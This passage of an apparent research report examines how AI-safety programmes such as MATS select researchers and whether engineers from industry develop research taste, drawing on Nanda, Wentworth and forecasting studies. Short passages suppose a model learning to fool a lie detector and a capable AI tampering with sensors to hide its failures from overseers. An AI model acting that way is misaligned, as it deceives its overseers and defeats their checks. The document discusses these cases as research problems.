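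Engineers can succeed in this programme, but Nanda doesn't report how many applied or how those he accepted compared with the PhD students. We can't compare the groups by publication either, because nearly everyone publishes and Nanda helps them all choose problems.

### MATS's test of taste

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used language models to grade each applicant's materials. For empirical research, it combined the grades into a score weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. Some of the applicants who passed this stage also took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares applicants' test results with whether any mentor put them on a ranked list of people to accept.

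| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Share that a mentor ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Met expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Misused AI | 24 | 12% |

If we picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one would have the higher taste test score about 63% of the time. The score for application materials did almost as well, at 62%, and its correlation with the taste test was only 0.03. Because the two scores overlap so little, combining them would raise the figure to about 68% if both follow a bell curve. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a gain of about five points from adding the first part of the taste test, though the confidence interval just reaches zero.

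The correlation of 0.03 suggests that a good record on paper barely predicts taste, though range restriction probably lowered the correlation, because the people who took the test had already passed a stage based largely on their records. A noisy test would also lower it. Mentors chose whether to use the test and presumably saw the results, so the scores may have influenced some of their rankings. The people who misused AI scored as well on average as the top group, so the test is also vulnerable to the problem that ruined Hume's test.

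### Coding scores and mentors' ratings

Mentors' rankings show whom they wanted to accept. For three earlier cohorts, MATS also has mentors' ratings of how fellows performed, which are much closer to what an alignment team cares about. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares these ratings with scores on CodeSignal, a standard industry coding test.

In 70–78% of comparisons between an accepted and a rejected MATS applicant, the accepted applicant had the higher coding score. But among fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' overall ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The scores didn't even predict ratings for research execution, where the correlations ranged from −0.09 to −0.04.

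This is rare evidence about performance in safety research, and it counts against selecting on coding ability. However, MATS presumably accepted people with mediocre coding scores only if they were impressive in other ways, so part of the result may be due to Berkson's paradox, which could hide a real benefit of coding ability. MATS (2026) also found that 60–70% of the variation in mentors' ratings reflects a single overall impression of the fellow, so the separate rating for execution may not measure execution well.

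Other information from applications predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the available features together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the three cohorts' ratings. These figures overstate how well applications predict ratings, because the samples had only 55–67 people. With 67 people, seven features unrelated to the ratings would explain about 11% of the variation on average.

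Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream that uses a five-hour research-engineering test, which 87 applicants completed in 2026. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the software-engineering grade on their applications correlated at 0.15 with their test scores. That was the highest correlation for any part of the application, but the confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.36. If a strong engineering record only weakly predicts performance on a research-engineering test, it is unlikely to be a good predictor of judgment about research directions.

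Nanda's trainees provide a small test of the project-based approach. Fourteen of them had failed MATS's central screening, yet mentors ranked about eight of those. Nanda evidently saw something in them that the graded applications had missed. However, most of the rankings came through his own separate process, so they don't independently confirm his judgment.

### Why taste is slow to learn

In a 2025 essay, Nanda defined taste as the intuition and judgment that guide a researcher in open-ended decisions. Taste covers choosing a problem, noticing which odd results deserve attention, designing an experiment that can separate two explanations, and seeing which finding is worth reporting. He divides it into four components. He thinks people acquire taste mostly by learning, though talent helps.

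| Component | What it involves | What five years of engineering probably adds |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | A quick sense that an idea is promising or a result suspicious | Good instincts about code, fewer about experiments on models |
| Conceptual framework | Understanding how models work and what each research technique can show | Some, if she has trained models |
| Strategic picture | Knowing which problems matter and what others have tried | Almost nothing about AI safety |
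| Conviction | Enough confidence to get through setbacks | Persistence, and perhaps too much confidence in a new field |

The last row may be a problem for successful engineers. Nanda warns that people usually become confident well before their intuitions are any good, and that taste from other fields often transfers poorly or brings unhelpful habits.

He compares intuition to a neural network, which needs many training examples. An engineer finds out within minutes or days whether her code works or her experiment was well designed, so she learns those skills fairly quickly. Feedback on her choice of problem takes longer. Olah also argued in 2021 that testing whether an idea is good often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste each year.

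If our applicant gets ten pieces of feedback on her code each working day, from tests, crashes and colleagues, she will have more than 11,000 after five years. If she also chooses three projects a year and learns how each turned out, she will have 15 pieces of feedback on her choice of projects. Quants get faster feedback from profit and loss, but that feedback is on questions about markets.

Fifteen project results are too few to judge a researcher's choices by. One researcher might choose projects that succeed 70% of the time, and another might choose projects that succeed 50% of the time. If each finishes three projects a year, the weaker chooser will have at least as many successes as the stronger one in about 46% of cases after one year and about 17% after five. A manager who waits a year to see whether a new engineer chooses projects well will learn little from how they turned out,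 and would do better to examine her reasons for choosing them.

Nanda advises newcomers to learn faster by getting more from each example. A newcomer can guess what her mentor will recommend before asking, then work out why if she was wrong. She can do the same with the results of published papers, and write down predictions about her own experiments.

Research taste takes years to learn, but an experienced researcher can use it to guide others in very little time. Nanda supervises each pair of fellows in a weekly 90-minute meeting, and describes his main role as lending them his taste while they develop their own. By this reasoning, a senior researcher could guide our applicant's choice of research direction in an hour or two a week.

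### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, measured one part of taste by asking people and models which of two ideas would work better. The ideas in each pair came from conference papers and had the same goal, such as jailbreaking a model. The judges read descriptions of both ideas without the results. The winner was the idea that did better on most of the benchmarks.

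The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 of these pairs and gave it summaries of earlier papers. It then chose the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Models without this training did about as well as guessing.

Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged 45 of the newer pairs, with five researchers to a pair and about nine minutes spent on each judgment. Their majority verdict was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained model was right for 29 (64.4%). Wen and colleagues afterwards used the same pairs to identify the best researcher on each topic, and even these researchers got only 60% right. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

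The experts' poor results don't show that they lack research taste. The model beat them by only seven pairs, which could be luck. It was also less accurate on these pairs than on the full set, so the pairs may have been unusually hard. Both ideas in each pair had appeared in published research, and few hopeless ideas reach a conference paper. Experienced researchers may be good at rejecting such ideas before anyone spends a month on them, but the test probably included too few to show this.

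Wen and colleagues also tested their model on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, and it was right in 21 (63.6%). Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea, so even modest accuracy could save a lot of work. With so few comparisons, though, random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

Language models did better in later studies. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) reported 77% accuracy for a small model trained on similar comparisons, against 61% for GPT-5. By October, general-purpose models could make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), five models predicted how much each of 269 ideas would change a program's score. The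 best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the size of the change.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models choose experiments over a whole project. It gave 24 human experts and 20 models a set of research problems and up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Participants described the experiments they wanted but wrote no code, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

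An employer could copy this design on a smaller scale. If every applicant uses the same coding agent, differences in their results should come mainly from the experiments they choose, so our applicant couldn't make up for poor choices with excellent code. But Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the research problems in advance and made progress easy to measure, so a test like theirs wouldn't show whether she can choose a problem.

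### How speed can replace taste

When results are easy to measure, a fast engineer can compensate for poor predictions by running more experiments. Suppose a team has ten ideas whose true gains follow a bell curve. One researcher tests only the idea she thinks is best. Another can't predict which will work, so she tests several at random and keeps the best one. The second column below gives the first researcher's average gain, in standard deviations above that of a typical idea.

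| Correlation between her predictions and the results | Average gain from her favourite | Random runs needed to do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 3 |
| 0.7 (about the level of Claude Opus 5.5) | 1.08 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 10 |

If experienced researchers predict as poorly as the experts in Wen and colleagues' study did, an engineer who can run experiments twice as fast as others is very valuable, even if she has no research taste. This is a good argument for hiring our applicant onto a team that already has a clear goal and a reliable measure of progress.

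The argument depends on how well the measure tracks safety. Suppose two methods aim to stop a model from lying, and the first cuts the lies that a detector catches from 12% to 2%, while the second cuts them only to 6%. Someone with good predictive judgment would have chosen the first. But if that method worked by teaching the model to fool the detector, it has made the model more dangerous. If a benchmark has a correlation of 0.2 with what matters for safety, picking the best of ten ideas by benchmark score improves what matters by only 0.2 × 1.54, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and if the correlation is zero, testing ideas faster doesn't help.

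Changing the criterion doesn't easily solve this. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned to judge papers partly from their citations, which measure what other researchers value. If a whole field is working on the wrong problems, people who join in will still be cited. The safety researchers' opinions that Baig and colleagues collected are a better criterion, but they could be wrong in the same way. The best model in that test, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those opinions on 60% of pairs, compared with 77% for other researchers. So AI seems to be further behind people at judging research directions than at choosing experiments for a fixed problem, although the two tests used different models.

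### Wentworth's streetlight argument

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks most of the field is working on the wrong problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where he can see, though he lost them in the park. The argument has two main parts, and neither assumes that researchers are lazy or dishonest.

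The first is about selection. Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and leaves for governance work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue so that a person can judge which side is right. He soon gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders support him. It is easy to see that Bob has produced something, but very hard to tell whether it makes humanity safer.

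This effect could be strong. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. In each round of funding, 10% of the first group and 80% of the second get results. Everyone with results stays, and half of the others leave. After three rounds, about 17 people remain on the hard problems and 73 on the easy ones, so 81% of the field works on easy problems. This would happen even if only the hard problems mattered. Wentworth accepts that it would also happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, so the model explains the drift toward easy problems but doesn't show that it is a mistake.

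The second part describes how a researcher comes to avoid a hard problem. Wentworth's third character, Carol, notices that a capable AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so researchers couldn't see the failure or learn from it. She sees no way to start on this problem, flinches, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, for example by reasoning that her work will help with current models, which can then solve the harder problem.

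Wentworth blames recruitment for much of this. University effective altruism groups had supplied many ordinary science and engineering students, who in Wentworth's view lacked the skill to see a way into the hard problems. Wentworth recommends recruiting people at roughly the level of a postdoctoral physicist, with years of technical study but not necessarily the degree, and says that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, doesn't provide comparable general skill.

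Wentworth's argument applies with some force to engineers from industry, though they aren't his target. Hiring managers reward fast, visible results, which our applicant is very good at producing. After three months she would probably have even more to show than Bob, and so even less reason to ask whether his problem matters. Of the candidates this report covers, Wentworth would probably like a quant who trained as a physicist best.

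People involved in MATS have described similar pressures. One organiser wrote in an online discussion that mentors increasingly care most about the ability to carry out research, and that many think fellows can learn research taste on the job. A mentor replied that most projects at a recent MATS showcase looked shallow, and that fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily assess. The mentor had started choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, even if they produced nothing.

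### The case for learning by experiment

Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on easy problems rather than the ones that matter, and links to other posts for evidence. A later reviewer of the post rejected that premise, arguing that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation of problems people can make progress on. The reviewer also said the post was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and pointed out that in many fields most work is poor but a few people still do good work.

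Prioritising by tractability can be reasonable. If one problem is 10 times as important as another but researchers are 50 times less likely to make progress on it, the easier problem is the better choice. Wentworth would presumably reply that even certain progress on the easier problems would contribute almost nothing to aligning an AI much more capable than people. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether work on today's models will help with future ones.

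Nanda tries to avoid choosing problems just because they are easy to study, without giving up experiments. He starts from the obstacles to safe advanced AI, then picks the parts that researchers can study on today's models. Since mid-2024 he has become more pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering models and has moved towards practical uses, such as monitoring models for harmful behaviour. If disappointing results prompted this change, it is an example of experiments correcting a bad direction, though only after years of work.

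Nanda also thinks people develop research taste by running experiments. He often mentors newcomers who are too attached to flawed ideas, and finds that seeing some of those ideas fail tends to help them a lot. An engineer who spends two years looking for the most important problem before starting will see very few ideas fail in that time. Nanda recommends starting with projects that give quick feedback and relying on a mentor for the larger choices.

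This is convincing for mistakes that experiments can reveal. A technique may fail on a larger model, or a simpler method may work just as well, and a good engineer will find out sooner than most. It is less convincing for Carol's problem, because an AI that tampers with its sensors may produce exactly the results researchers hope to see. Researchers could build artificial cases of tampering and test whether their methods catch them, but someone would first have to decide that this was worth doing.

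A second reviewer liked Wentworth's post more than the first did, but questioned its assumption that good researchers must aim directly at the central problem, and thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity and taste, if these were well enough developed. An engineer in her first year will find that condition hard to meet.

### What each side expects of engineers from industry

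Neither Wentworth nor Nanda has made a formal forecast about such hires, but their arguments lead to different expectations.

| Stage | If Wentworth is right | If Nanda is right |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Many tangible results on tractable problems | Many tangible results on problems a mentor helped to choose |
| Small decisions about experiments | They improve, but in the service of the wrong questions | They improve within months |
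| Choice of problem after several years | Still mostly whatever is easy to measure | Slowly improving, with some engineers leading good projects of their own |
| What would help most | Years of technical study, and colleagues who work on the hard problems | More research, with good mentors and honest reviews of failures |

Both sides expect our applicant to do well at first, so a good first-year rating or an early paper would not settle the disagreement. Her later decisions would be more informative. If engineers like her often abandon productive projects because they come to doubt that the work matters, Wentworth is too pessimistic about them. The selection argument looks stronger if they abandon projects only when they stop getting results.

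To test engineers' judgment about research directions properly, someone would have to record why they chose and dropped projects over several years, and have reviewers from both camps assess those choices without knowing who made them. The reviewers might well disagree, but a project that both camps thought worthwhile would be better evidence of good judgment than a paper count.
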